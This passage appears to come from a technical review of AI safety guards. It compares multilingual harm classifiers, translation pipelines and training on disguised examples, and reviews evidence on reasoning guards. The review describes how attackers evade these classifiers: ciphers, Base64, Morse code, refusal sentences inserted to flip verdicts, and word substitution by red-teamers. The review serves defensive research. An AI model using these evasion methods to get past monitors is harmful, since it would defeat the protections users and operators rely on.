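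The delay from translation is a particular problem for a live filter that checks text as the chatbot writes it. German and Japanese often put the verb at the end of a sentence, so a filter that translates one sentence at a time may have to wait for the whole sentence before its meaning is clear. The live version of Qwen3Guard avoids this wait by labeling each token of the original text as it appears.

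Using an outside translation service reduces privacy because the service receives a copy of users' conversations, which may include medical or legal details. An operator can avoid this by running a translation model on its own servers, as X-Guard's design allows, but then has to maintain the model and may get poorer translations in rare languages.

A language detector can also make mistakes, especially with short responses, mixed languages, or Hindi written in Latin letters. If it mistakes a Hindi response for English, the English judge receives text it may be unable to read. An attacker could try to cause this error by asking the chatbot to begin its answer with an English paragraph. An operator could avoid relying on the detector by translating every response, but this would delay English responses too.

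### Which to choose

When a response is in a widely used language and the judge is a capable multilingual model, the evidence favours judging it in its own language. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 agreed with people about as well in several of these languages as in English, so translating first could gain little and would add delay and translation errors.

Translation is easier to justify when the operator has to use a judge that is weak outside English, as WildGuard is in Arabic, and has a good translator for the language. Translation may cause the judge to miss some harmful responses but still improve its performance overall. The evidence for this is indirect, because X-Guard's results compare different guards, not the same guard with and without translation. A guard trained in many languages might not need a translator.

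For low-resource languages, neither method has been shown to be reliable, and the right choice depends on how much time there is. An evaluator can run both and ask native speakers to label the responses on which the verdicts differ. They should also label a sample of the others, because if the judge misses a local threat in the original and the translator fails to convey it, both verdicts will be "safe". A live filter can't wait for human labels, but it can flag a response if either version is judged harmful. If judging each version wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, this rule will flag between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how much the errors overlap. The extra false alarms will affect speakers of those languages.

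## How far does multilingual training data close the language gap?

A guard that has learned to judge many languages can read a response as it stands, without a translator's delay and mistakes. Some of these guards do almost as well in Arabic as in English. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, give F1 scores by language for the responses in PolyGuardPrompts, the test set that accompanies PolyGuard:

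| Guard | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic | Average, 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 74.5 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 44.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.7 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | 77.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 77.2 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B, strict mode) | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| OpenGuardrails | 93.5 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 97.2 |

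The last row is Wang and Li's own guard, and the others appear to come from the Qwen Team's comparison. Each of the test's 1,709 conversations appears in all 17 languages, so the content is the same in every column. From English to Arabic, Qwen3Guard's score drops by less than one point and WildGuard's drops by 30. The two guards differ even more on requests. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic requests, WildGuard falls from 93.9 in English to 17.3 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard falls from 92.1 to 88.4.

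WildGuard's score of 44 in Arabic could come mainly from missed harm or from false alarms. A guard that caught 30% of the harmful responses and was right in 85% of its flags would score 44 while missing most of the harm. A guard that caught 90% of the harmful responses but was right in only 29% of its flags would also score 44. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the responses in this test are harmful, and at that share the second guard would flag more than two in five harmless responses.

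OpenGuardrails' 19-point lead over Qwen3Guard needs independent confirmation. PolyGuard's human annotators often disagreed about which texts were harmful, so a guard that reproduces the test's labels almost perfectly may have seen similar items in training. Wang and Li do not describe any check for this overlap.

The table cannot show whether Qwen3Guard's even scores come from its training data or its base model, because it differs from WildGuard in both. WildGuard is built on Mistral 7B and was trained on English data. Qwen3Guard is built on Qwen3, was trained on more than 1.19 million examples and covers 119 languages. PolyGuard offers a partial comparison, because its versions use different base models trained on the same multilingual dataset. Lenin and colleagues report that, on the same responses, the versions with 7 and 8 billion parameters average 74.1 and 73.8, although they come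 from different model families. The version with 0.5 billion parameters scores 66.8. Among larger models, the choice of base model seems to matter less than the data, though PolyGuard's training and test data also come from the same sources.

### How developers make multilingual safety data

Most multilingual safety data starts as English. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, turned an English dataset from NVIDIA into 386,661 examples in nine languages, without human annotators:

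1. A language model picks out the texts that refer to a particular culture.
2. Another model rewrites those texts, still in English, for the target culture. It might replace a joke about one ethnic group with a joke about a group that people in the target country more often mock. Four models then label the new text, and it stays in the dataset only if their majority label matches the original one.
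3. Google Translate puts everything into the target language.
4. A program translates the result back into English and discards it if an English guard now gives it a different label. Another model rates the translation's quality, and the worst translations are dropped.

Most of the multilingual data comes from translation, which can introduce errors in the labels as well as the wording. Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate partly because language models may refuse to translate harmful text. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, Sangameswaran, Preetham S and Lenin (2026) used language models to translate requests into 46 languages and found a refusal in Swahili stored as a harmless request. They now check for refusals by comparing the meaning of each translation with a set of standard refusals. They still typically lose 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in a language to refusals. For Yoruba, repeated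 words made up more than 27% of one model's output.

The filters also remove good examples when back-translation goes wrong. Sangameswaran and colleagues used a second model to check whether each translated harmful request kept its intent. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so they turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, the languages with the least reliable translations.

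Cultural adaptation replaces names, festivals and insults that would mean little to local readers. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5, and some texts came back unchanged. The rule in step 2 removes texts whose label changes, such as a remark that is harmless in the United States but a serious threat in India. A guard can therefore learn local versions of harms that Americans already recognise, but few harms that exist only elsewhere. Adding cultural adaptation raised the average F1 on responses by 0.1 points on Joshi and colleagues' own test and lowered it by 0.6 points on PolyGuardPrompts.

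PolyGuard's training data also include real chatbot conversations in languages other than English. These contain slang and local topics that a translated English dataset lacks. But they have no English original to copy a label from, so they need their own labels. PolyGuard used GPT-4o to label them, so any mistakes GPT-4o makes in a language it handles poorly become part of the guard's training data.

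Developers must also translate harmless examples. An early version of HaloGuard 1.0 was trained with translations of only the harmful requests, and it learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

### One base model, with and without multilingual data

Joshi and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They compared an earlier NVIDIA guard, trained on English data only, with new guards built on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first new guard learned from plain translations. The final one also had culturally adapted texts, translated jailbreak examples and stricter filtering. The scores are F1, averaged over up to nine languages including English:

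| Test | English data only | Translated data | Final guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, CultureGuard's own test | 79.0 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Responses, PolyGuardPrompts | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| Requests, average of six tests | 61.1 | 82.8 | 85.8 |
| Average of all eight | 64.2 | 81.7 | 84.2 |

The rise from 64 to 82 in the last row comes mainly from requests, which gained 22 points with translated data. Responses gained 6.5 points in one test and 2.9 in the other.

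On the responses in CultureGuard's own test, the English-only guard had an F1 score of 87.3 in English and averaged 77.9 in the other eight languages. Training on translated data raised that average to 85.2, closing 77% of the gap. On PolyGuardPrompts, this guard closed 39% of the gap and the final guard closed 63%. PolyGuardPrompts is the fairer test because CultureGuard's own test came from the same process as the training data. These percentages could change if the guards were compared at the same false positive rate, which Joshi and colleagues do not report.

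Some of the improvement on requests may come from the guard being stricter. Three of the six non-English request tests contain only harmful items, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score. On one of these tests, MultiJail, the English-only guard detected 43% of harmful Arabic requests and the guard trained with translated data detected 86%.

English-only training may also have created part of the gap. With a suitable prompt and no guard training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.6 on requests in Joshi and colleagues' own test. The English-only guard built on it scored 63.9, and the guard trained with translated data scored 84.8. On responses, the three scores were 78.5, 79.0 and 85.5. Learning to judge English requests seems to have made the model worse at judging requests in other languages, so part of the gain from multilingual data came from reversing that loss.

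A few languages were enough for most of the gain. Joshi and colleagues trained guards on 2 to 12 languages and tested each on 17:

| Training languages | Responses, own test | Responses, PolyGuardPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (English and Hindi) | 80.4 | 68.1 |
| 4 (adding Arabic and Japanese) | 84.2 | 73.3 |
| 6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |
| 9 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| 12 | 84.7 | 73.2 |

Going from two training languages to four raised F1 by 4 to 5 points, and adding eight more made almost no further difference. The 17 test languages include the training languages, so part of the early gain is simply better performance in Arabic and Japanese.

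### Languages missing from the training data

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) relied on this kind of transfer to cover 100 languages with training data in 13. They started from XLM-R, a model that was trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages and turns each sentence into a list of numbers. They translated the same sentences into every language, averaged the lists for each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. They then trained the guard on a safety dataset translated into one or two widely used languages from each group.

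The larger, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the guard averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English across six benchmarks. In 11 less-resourced languages absent from its safety training, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese, it scored between 82.6 and 86.3. Bansal and Mishra do not report results for requests and responses separately or give false positive rates, so it is impossible to tell from these scores how much of the transfer is better judgement.

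Training data in the target language added little. A guard trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 on Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. On Sindhi, the Hindi guard scored slightly higher than one trained on Sindhi, at 86.1 against 85.6. Training on a language from the same region mattered somewhat more. On Indian languages, a guard trained on Chinese scored 82.7, while the Hindi guard scored 86.3. But on East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese guard led by less than a point. Training on both Hindi and Chinese gave the best results in both regions.

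XLM-R was pretrained on text in all of these languages before its safety training, which explains why transfer works at all. The guard could do much worse on a language missing from the pretraining data. The non-English test sets were also machine-translated, so the guard may have done well partly because translated harmful requests are structured like the English originals.

### False alarms in Hindi and Thai

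The two HaloGuard papers report errors in a form that separates missed harm from false alarms. HaloGuard 1.0 judges requests, and its training data cover English and 46 other languages. HaloGuard 2.0 judges responses token by token as the chatbot writes them, and its multilingual version learned from about 1.06 million PolyGuard responses in 17 languages. The table compares the versions with 0.8 billion parameters on PolyGuardPrompts:

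| Languages | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Ten European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 12.8% | 22.2% |

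(For requests, Sangameswaran and colleagues label the last two rows Southeast Asian and Indic, but their overall averages fit a test with one language in each.)

HaloGuard 1.0 flags about two thirds of harmless requests in Hindi and Thai. A larger version, with 4 billion parameters, still flags 61% in Hindi and 53% in Thai. Sangameswaran and colleagues compare these rates with an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from other benchmarks. The English rate on the same test as Hindi and Thai is 22.1%, so the guard flags too many harmless requests in every language, but especially in those two.

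HaloGuard's developers attribute its weak results in Indian and Southeast Asian languages to a shortage of harmful examples in those languages. Their own figures contradict this: harmful requests make up 29% of the Indic data and 30% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard does much better. The test probably doesn't explain the gap either, because Joshi and colleagues found that PolyGuard-Qwen's F1 on the same requests is only 4 to 5 points lower in Hindi and Thai than in English. The base model may be the cause, since both HaloGuards are built on Qwen3.5 and both are weakest in these languages.

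HaloGuard 2.0 averages an F1 of 83.1 on responses across the 17 languages, flagging 6.1% of harmless responses and missing 7.5% of harmful ones. Its F1 is 5 points above Qwen3Guard's in the first table, but Lenin and colleagues had used the test, PolyGuardPrompts, to improve the guard. Their first version, trained on PolyGuard data, scored 64.9 and missed 31.7% of harmful responses. They then generated new training examples modelled on its errors on the test. No conversation from the test appears in the PolyGuard training data, but the new examples targeted weaknesses that the test had revealed, so the guard might score well below 83 on different responses.

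Lenin and colleagues also found that training on responses can teach a guard to judge the request instead. They tested the first version of their English guard on 332 pairs of responses to the same request, where only one response in each pair turned harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless one, which suggests that it was deciding from the request. In its training data, 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so it rarely needed the later text to classify them. They corrected this with pairs of harmless and harmful answers to the same request. PolyGuard's data do not mark where harm begins in a response, and the pair test covered only English, so the multilingual guard may still have some of this weakness.

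### When the translated test is easier than the original

Translated tests can make a guard look better than it is in other languages. Joshi and colleagues scored the responses with cultural references separately. On these, the English-only guard had an F1 of 81 in English and 91 to 92 in German, Spanish and French. This is probably because the filters had removed the difficult cases, rather than because a guard trained on English understood German better. An adapted text survived only if several models, including the English-only guard itself, agreed with its label. The final guard shows the same pattern, with an F1 of 81 in English and 92 to 97 in the other eight languages.

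Translated benchmarks can also favour a guard that does worse on culture-specific text. The larger version of CREST beat the smaller one on translated benchmarks in all 11 unseen languages. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, whose texts were written about particular cultures rather than translated from a standard English benchmark, Bansal and Mishra found that the larger version scored 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. PolyGuard-Qwen, whose training data include real multilingual conversations, scored 75.7. DuoGuard scored 76.6, although it has only 0.5 billion parameters and was the weakest small guard on the English benchmarks, so neither size nor English performance predicted the result.

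The drop is not universal. On IndicSafe, another set with local safety labels, the larger version of CREST scored 81.8 in the original Indian languages and 84.9 on English translations of the same texts. This 3-point difference is a better estimate of the language gap than comparing two unrelated benchmarks, although translation errors may also affect it.

### What multilingual training costs

A trained multilingual guard takes no more compute to run than an English one of the same size, which is its main advantage over translating each response. Training also takes little compute by the standards of language models. Lenin and colleagues trained the first version of their multilingual guard in 6.9 hours on two H100 processors. Good labels are harder to get than compute, because automatic filters depend on models that may not read the language well.

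Multilingual training can slightly reduce performance in English. Joshi and colleagues' final guard scored 1.0 and 1.5 points lower on English responses than the English-only guard, though the guard trained on plain translations scored marginally higher than both. The mix of training examples also affects detection. When Sangameswaran and colleagues added translations without a limit, harmless translated requests grew to 66% of the data and the guard caught fewer harmful requests in English. They then capped the number of translations and protected the English examples from removal.

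Mixed-language text is a separate problem because most translated examples contain a single language. On requests that switch between languages, CREST's two versions scored 93.2 and 92.5, PolyGuard-Qwen scored 90.6, and Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9. Multilingual training can therefore help with mixed-language text even without mixed examples. Bansal and Mishra give no false positive rate for this test either.

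Training a guard on Thai or Arabic text does not help it read Base64, so Sangameswaran and colleagues separately applied encodings and character changes to part of their data. They altered both harmful and harmless requests so that the guard would not treat an encoding as evidence of harm.

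## Does training on disguised examples help with disguises the judge has not seen?

Sangameswaran and colleagues added wrapped training examples, in the form of encoded requests, to HaloGuard's data. A developer makes such examples by applying a wrapper to labelled plain text and keeping the label, then trains the judge on both versions. A program can apply most wrappers, so the extra examples take little work to make. Training on them doesn't make the finished judge slower to run.

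Training on disguised examples can work well when attackers use a disguise from the training data. It also seems to help with close variants, although the evidence for this comes from requests rather than responses. Results for new types of disguise are harder to interpret, because a judge can score well on them without having learned to read them.

### The four cells

Suppose a developer wants a guard to handle responses in Base64 and trains it on 1,000 examples of each kind:

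| | Plain | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the developer leaves out the harmless Base64 examples, the rule "flag everything in Base64" is correct on all the encoded training data and much easier to learn than decoding. An early version of HaloGuard 1.0 learned a similar rule for Chinese. When the harmless examples are included, the rule is wrong on half of the encoded examples, so the guard has to use their content to do better.

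A test needs the same four cells. In this invented example, the numbers are the responses flagged out of 100 in each cell:

| Training data | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, Base64 | Harmless, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 90 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| No harmless Base64 | 90 | 5 | 98 | 97 |
| All four cells | 90 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

The guard trained without harmless Base64 looks best in tests that use only harmful text, but it flags nearly everything in Base64. The guard trained on all four cells closes (50 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 50% of the robustness gap with no extra false alarms.

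That improvement is possible only if the guard can decode some Base64. A guard that can't decode any can do no better than give every encoded example a 50% probability of harm. Training on harmless encoded examples keeps the guard from treating the encoding itself as a sign of harm, but it doesn't teach the guard to decode.

The ratio of harmful to harmless examples also matters. With 1,000 harmful and 50 harmless examples in Base64, a judge that flags everything in Base64 is still correct on 95% of them.

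### When refusals fill only one cell

The refusal sentences that made WildGuard pass harmful responses exploit a different kind of gap in its training data, which contain no harmful responses with refusal wording. Feng and colleagues trace this gap to how such data are produced. Developers often get harmless responses from a chatbot with safety training, which tends to refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from one without it. Wrapped examples carry the same risk if the harmful and harmless ones come from different sources, because the guard can learn to recognise the source.

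Training on a few refusals labelled harmful may not be enough to stop an opening refusal from changing a judge's verdict. In the training data for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning, 114 of 19,750 refusals have a harmful label. For 16% of harmful responses, the 8-billion-parameter version still changed its verdict when at least one of three refusal sentences was placed at the start, compared with 6% for three control sentences. For the 1-billion-parameter version, the figures were 22% and 5%.

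The less vulnerable guards were trained on Aegis2, whose developers had added 5,200 safe responses that refuse directly, explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject. Because these responses were all safe, they did not supply the missing combination of refusal wording and harmful content. They may have helped by giving the guards signs of a safe response other than refusal wording.

Most refusals open a response, but the guards also changed their verdicts when Feng and colleagues put the sentence in the middle or at the end. In the worst combination of test set and position, WildGuard changed its verdict on 59% of the harmful responses. To repair the shortcut, Feng and colleagues suppressed internal components that they had chosen using refusals at the start of a response. The suppression also worked at the other two positions and on a held-out dataset.

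### The same wrapper in training and in use

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, tested the easiest case, in which the judge is trained and tested on the same disguise. They used two guards, Llama Guard 3 and a 435-million-parameter model they had trained to imitate it. They trained both further on 25 harmful requests and responses written in ASCII codes, which replace each character with a number. They mixed in ordinary examples to preserve the guards' ability to judge plain text.

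Lee and colleagues measured AUPRC, a summary of a judge's precision at every level of detection, where 1 is perfect. Before the extra training, both guards scored below 0.5 on the encoded pairs. Afterwards, the small guard scored above 0.9 on those pairs and stayed above 0.8 on ordinary text. Llama Guard 3, which has about 18 times as many parameters, still performed poorly.

The small guard probably didn't learn to decode ASCII from 25 examples. Training ran for 200 steps, enough to show it each pair dozens of times, so it more likely learned what the encoded text looks like, or even memorised particular pairs. The description of the experiment mentions no harmless text in ASCII codes, so a guard that flagged every long string of numbers could have scored just as well. The result shows how quickly a developer can block a known cipher, which is useful if the service has little legitimate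 traffic in that cipher.

### Variants of a known attack

An attacker whose Caesar cipher stops working can switch to Morse code. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether training on one version of an attack protects against another. They tested requests only, in four steps:

1. They collected at least one successful request for each of six attack strategies.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote imitations of each request, aimed at other harmful goals. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
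3. They trained Llama Guard 2 on the imitations and an equal number of ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
4. They adjusted the guard's threshold so that the system would refuse as many ordinary requests as before.

They then attacked the system with new requests using the same strategies, and with variants that the guard had not seen. Three of the strategies involve wrappers:

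| Strategy | Version in training | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Morse code |
| Request hidden in a writing task | Completing a table or a Python program | Completing a paragraph |
| Gradual escalation over several turns | Plain text | Base64, or numbers in place of letters |

With one observed example per strategy, training reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the variants, averaged over three chatbots. The four other methods that Peng and colleagues tried did worse on the variants. One used a language model to write search patterns that match known attacks. These patterns worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on the variants than training did, as one would expect of a method that matches exact wording.

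The imitations accounted for much of the gain. Across both test sets, 12% of attacks succeeded when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed requests, but 1.3% succeeded with 1,000 attempts at imitation per strategy.

The average leaves some doubt about whether the defense worked on Morse code. If all six strategies had been equally successful at first and the defense had failed completely on one, about 17% of the original successes would have remained, not 6%. But small chatbots often can't read ciphers, so few cipher attacks may have succeeded in the first place.

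The guard may also have caught Morse code without understanding it. Its harmless training examples were ordinary requests from WildChat, and there is no sign that Peng and colleagues encoded any of them, so the guard could have learned to flag any text that looked unlike WildChat. It might therefore have blocked harmless messages in Morse code as well. Peng and colleagues also measured false alarms on WildChat, and they note that the guard's low refusal rate may partly reflect its training on that data.

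Some of the imitations also no longer fit their labels after the change. In one example that Peng and colleagues give of a failed imitation, the language model was supposed to write a request in ASCII codes for instructions on hacking into a network. Its output decodes to a muddled question about building a device that needs no password and ensuring "secure access". A guard trained on such examples is even more likely to rely on the encoding, because the content is no longer clearly harmful.

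### Wrappers absent from the training data

Anthropic ran a much larger test, with wrappers that its developers had deliberately left out of training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built two classifiers to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with chemical weapons. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads only the response and updates its verdict at each token.

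Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless topics. A model without safety training wrote requests and responses on those topics. They then translated and paraphrased the texts, changed the instructions that frame the conversation, applied known jailbreak techniques, and combined these changes.

Training on harmless topics improved detection as well as reducing false positives. Adding synthetic examples of these topics to a general pool of harmless text raised robustness by over 40%. A guard that can tell school chemistry from weapons work can use a lower threshold for flagging text and still stay within its limit on false positives.

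For the main test, Sharma and colleagues prepared 5,681 attacks using jailbreak techniques and text changes that were not in the training data. They kept only attacks that a model without safety training could understand and answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14% of the attacks, while the system with both classifiers blocked more than 95%.

That result combines the two classifiers with the chatbot's own refusals. When Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers separately at a fixed false positive rate, the output classifier did better on the new attacks than on familiar ones. They suggest two reasons. The new wrappers were on the requests, so the responses may still have been in a form the output classifier had seen, as when a model answers a strangely encoded request in plain English. Early experiments also suggested that the new attacks were more likely to make the chatbot write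 poor answers, which may have looked suspicious to the classifier.

If the first reason is right, the test provides little evidence about responses in unfamiliar wrappers. The second means the classifier may have been detecting the side effects of an attack rather than harmful content. Harmless requests in the same new wrappers should produce equally clumsy answers, so testing the classifier on those answers could check this. The false positive tests instead used ordinary conversations and chemistry questions.

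The system also avoids having to read ciphered text. Its input classifier has instructions to flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher, "regardless of the actual content", and any conversation it finds completely unintelligible. This policy is defensible for a service meant to block help with chemical weapons, because few honest users need an answer in code, but an operator could not apply it to Thai. Because the classifier can flag a cipher without decoding it, success against a new cipher does not prove transfer.

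The experiments on scale are better evidence that training helps somewhat with unseen disguises. Detection generally improved as Sharma and colleagues added more kinds of change to the training data. On requests, larger classifiers also had a smaller drop in detection between familiar attacks and new ones. Feng and colleagues found that size helped in three families of guard models too. On average, the smaller model changed its verdict when a refusal sentence was added 6 to 7 percentage points more often than the larger one.

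A judge trained on some disguises can still do badly on others, even ones that look less exotic than a cipher, such as the informal rewrites that Oblakov and colleagues' Russian guard often missed. Human attackers also had more success with wording than with codes against an earlier version of Anthropic's system. They spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying encodings, role-play and many other methods. The most successful attempts mainly involved replacing incriminating words with innocent ones or eliciting very long answers. Nobody found a method that worked on all ten test questions, but that version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

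### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

The later version, which Sharma and colleagues used in the test of new wrappers, was far less strict. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The increase was larger for chemistry. In 1,000 real conversations on the subject, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the chatbot refused by itself. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry items in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

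The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot, almost all of it from processing requests. The two classifiers were the same size, but the average conversation contained 19,323 input tokens and only 607 output tokens. The output classifier therefore processed about 3% of the tokens and accounted for about 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points. Judging responses alone would have been much cheaper, but the input classifier also blocks requests that set up a code the output classifier could not decode from the response alone.

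### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

Wrapped training examples tell a judge the correct answer for each version of a text. A developer can also penalise the judge for treating the versions differently. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tried this with reward models. They paraphrased each response in a training set and minimised

loss = (R(x, y) − s)² + α × (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

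where x is the request, y the response, ỹ its paraphrase, s the score from the training data, and R the reward model's score. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards consistency. The weight α was 10. If the correct score is 4 and the model gives 4 to the original and 2 to the paraphrase, the first term is 0 and the second is 10 × 2² = 40. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained another model by simply adding the paraphrases as extra examples with the same score s.

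They tested the models on pairs of responses from RewardBench, a public benchmark, by measuring how often the model preferred the better response. They then altered the pairs in 28 ways, including typing errors, look-alike letters, extra punctuation and jailbreak prompts. The last column applies the share of the gap closed to these accuracy figures:

| Type of pair | Standard model, original | Standard model, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered | Share of gap closed |
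|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% | 28% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% | 22% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% | −24% |

Wu and colleagues report that the penalty roughly halved the accuracy loss on difficult chat, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose by only 3.6 points, which recovers 22% of the 16.6-point loss.

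The model had trained only on paraphrases but still became more accurate on altered chat and reasoning pairs, most of which involved other kinds of change. In all four categories, it also did better on the altered pairs than the model given paraphrases as extra training examples.

Safety pairs are the closest to a harm judge's work, since they test whether the model prefers refusals to harmful answers. The penalty reduced accuracy on both the original and the altered safety pairs. Subtracting the reported drops from the original accuracy suggests, however, that accuracy rose slightly on paraphrased pairs, from about 73% to 75%, and fell from about 75% to 73% on pairs with other changes. Wu and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. But the data contained no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, and accuracy on altered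 reasoning pairs still improved. None of the tests used encoded responses, since the benchmark's one kind of cipher was applied only to requests.

A developer could train a harm judge with the same penalty, using wrapped text in place of the paraphrase, but this could make the judge worse on plain text if it can't read the wrapper. Suppose harmful text should score 1 and harmless text 0, and the judge gives every Base64 response the same score because it can't tell them apart. With α = 10, the loss is lowest when all Base64 text scores 0.5, plain harmful text about 0.55 and plain harmless text about 0.45. The judge becomes more consistent mainly by becoming less confident about plain text it used to judge correctly. The penalty is therefore better suited to wrappers the judge can already read, such as changes of style, than to ciphers it can't read.

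## Does a judge do better if it reasons about the framing first?

A judge can miss the harm in a story even when it can read all the text. The HarmBench judge, for example, missed three times as many harmful responses after another model rewrote them as stories. Penalising a judge for scoring two versions of a text differently does not teach it which parts of a story matter. A reasoning guard may be able to work this out because it writes an analysis before giving its verdict.

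The evidence for reasoning is mixed. Reasoning helps a judge apply an unfamiliar policy, and guards that reason do well on requests in many languages. The gains are small when guards judge responses, and reasoning can greatly reduce detection when the guard is allowed to flag only 1% of harmless text. The studies' main results don't separate stories from other text, so we can't tell from them how much of the storytelling gap reasoning closes.

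### Judging a story in three steps

Suppose a policy forbids working instructions for burglary but allows crime fiction. In two invented responses, a thief opens a lock. A sound analysis would go through the same three steps for each:

| Step | The thief teaches an apprentice | The thief works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Name the frame | Dialogue in a crime story | Narration in a crime story |
| List what a reader could use without the story | The tools, the order of the steps, and the signs that each step has worked | Nothing beyond the fact that locks can be picked |
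| Apply the policy | Harmful, because the dialogue gives instructions | Harmless, because the story reports a crime without explaining it |

A judge that stops after the first step may wrongly decide that a text is safe because it is only fiction, or suspicious because fiction is a common trick. The second step should also check whether any instructions in the text are complete enough to follow.

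The outcome of the third step depends on the policy. Some policies forbid any depiction of certain things, such as the sexual abuse of children. Under such a rule, a story can be harmful even if it teaches the reader nothing.

### How developers train a reasoning guard

Developers usually have a larger model, the teacher, write the analyses that the guard learns from. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, built guards for English requests and responses in three steps:

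1. They gave the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, a safety policy, a request with its response, and the correct label. The teacher then explained why the label was correct.
2. They read 100 of the explanations and found repetition, needless length and open references to the label. They filtered out such faults with fixed rules and a second model, and had the teacher write replacements.
3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write an analysis and then a verdict, this time without seeing the label.

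Because the teacher is given the label in advance, it can write a convincing justification for a wrong one. For example, if an annotator marks a harmless thriller as harmful because it mentions a bomb, the guard may learn to apply the same reasoning to other thrillers.

Some developers add reinforcement learning, usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the guard writes several analyses of the same text and a program scores each one. Training then makes the analyses that scored above the group's average more likely.

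Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, used this method for a guard that judges requests in several languages. Their score adds four parts:

reward = format + verdict + reasoning + language

The format and the verdict each earn 1 if correct and −1 if not. For the third part, a second model predicts the label from the guard's analysis, and its confidence is added to the guard's score if the guard's verdict is right and subtracted if it is wrong. The fourth part is a bonus of at most 1 for reasoning in the language of the request. With a correct format, a confidence of 0.9 and no language bonus, a right verdict earns 1 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.9 and a wrong one earns 1 − 1 − 0.9 = −0.9.

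Reinforcement learning raised MrGuard's F1 by 3 to 5 points on three sets of requests. But when Sreedhar and colleagues applied it to examples that their guard found difficult, the overall score fell. Neither study's reward directly checks whether the analysis is sound, so a guard can be rewarded for a poor argument that reaches the right verdict.

### A line about framing in the rubric

With a prompted judge, an evaluator can add a line to the rubric, such as "Judge what a reader could learn from the response, even if it appears in a story, a role-play or a lesson." This needs no training data and adds only a few words to the prompt, but the judge still has to apply the instruction correctly.

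Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, tested how well models follow a changed policy. One of their tests added new rules for an online shop, and the other widened or narrowed existing categories of harm. They ran two general-purpose Qwen3 models with and without reasoning:

| Judge | New rules: detection | New rules: precision | Changed categories: detection | Changed categories: precision |
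|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 86% | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 72% | 92% | 95% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |

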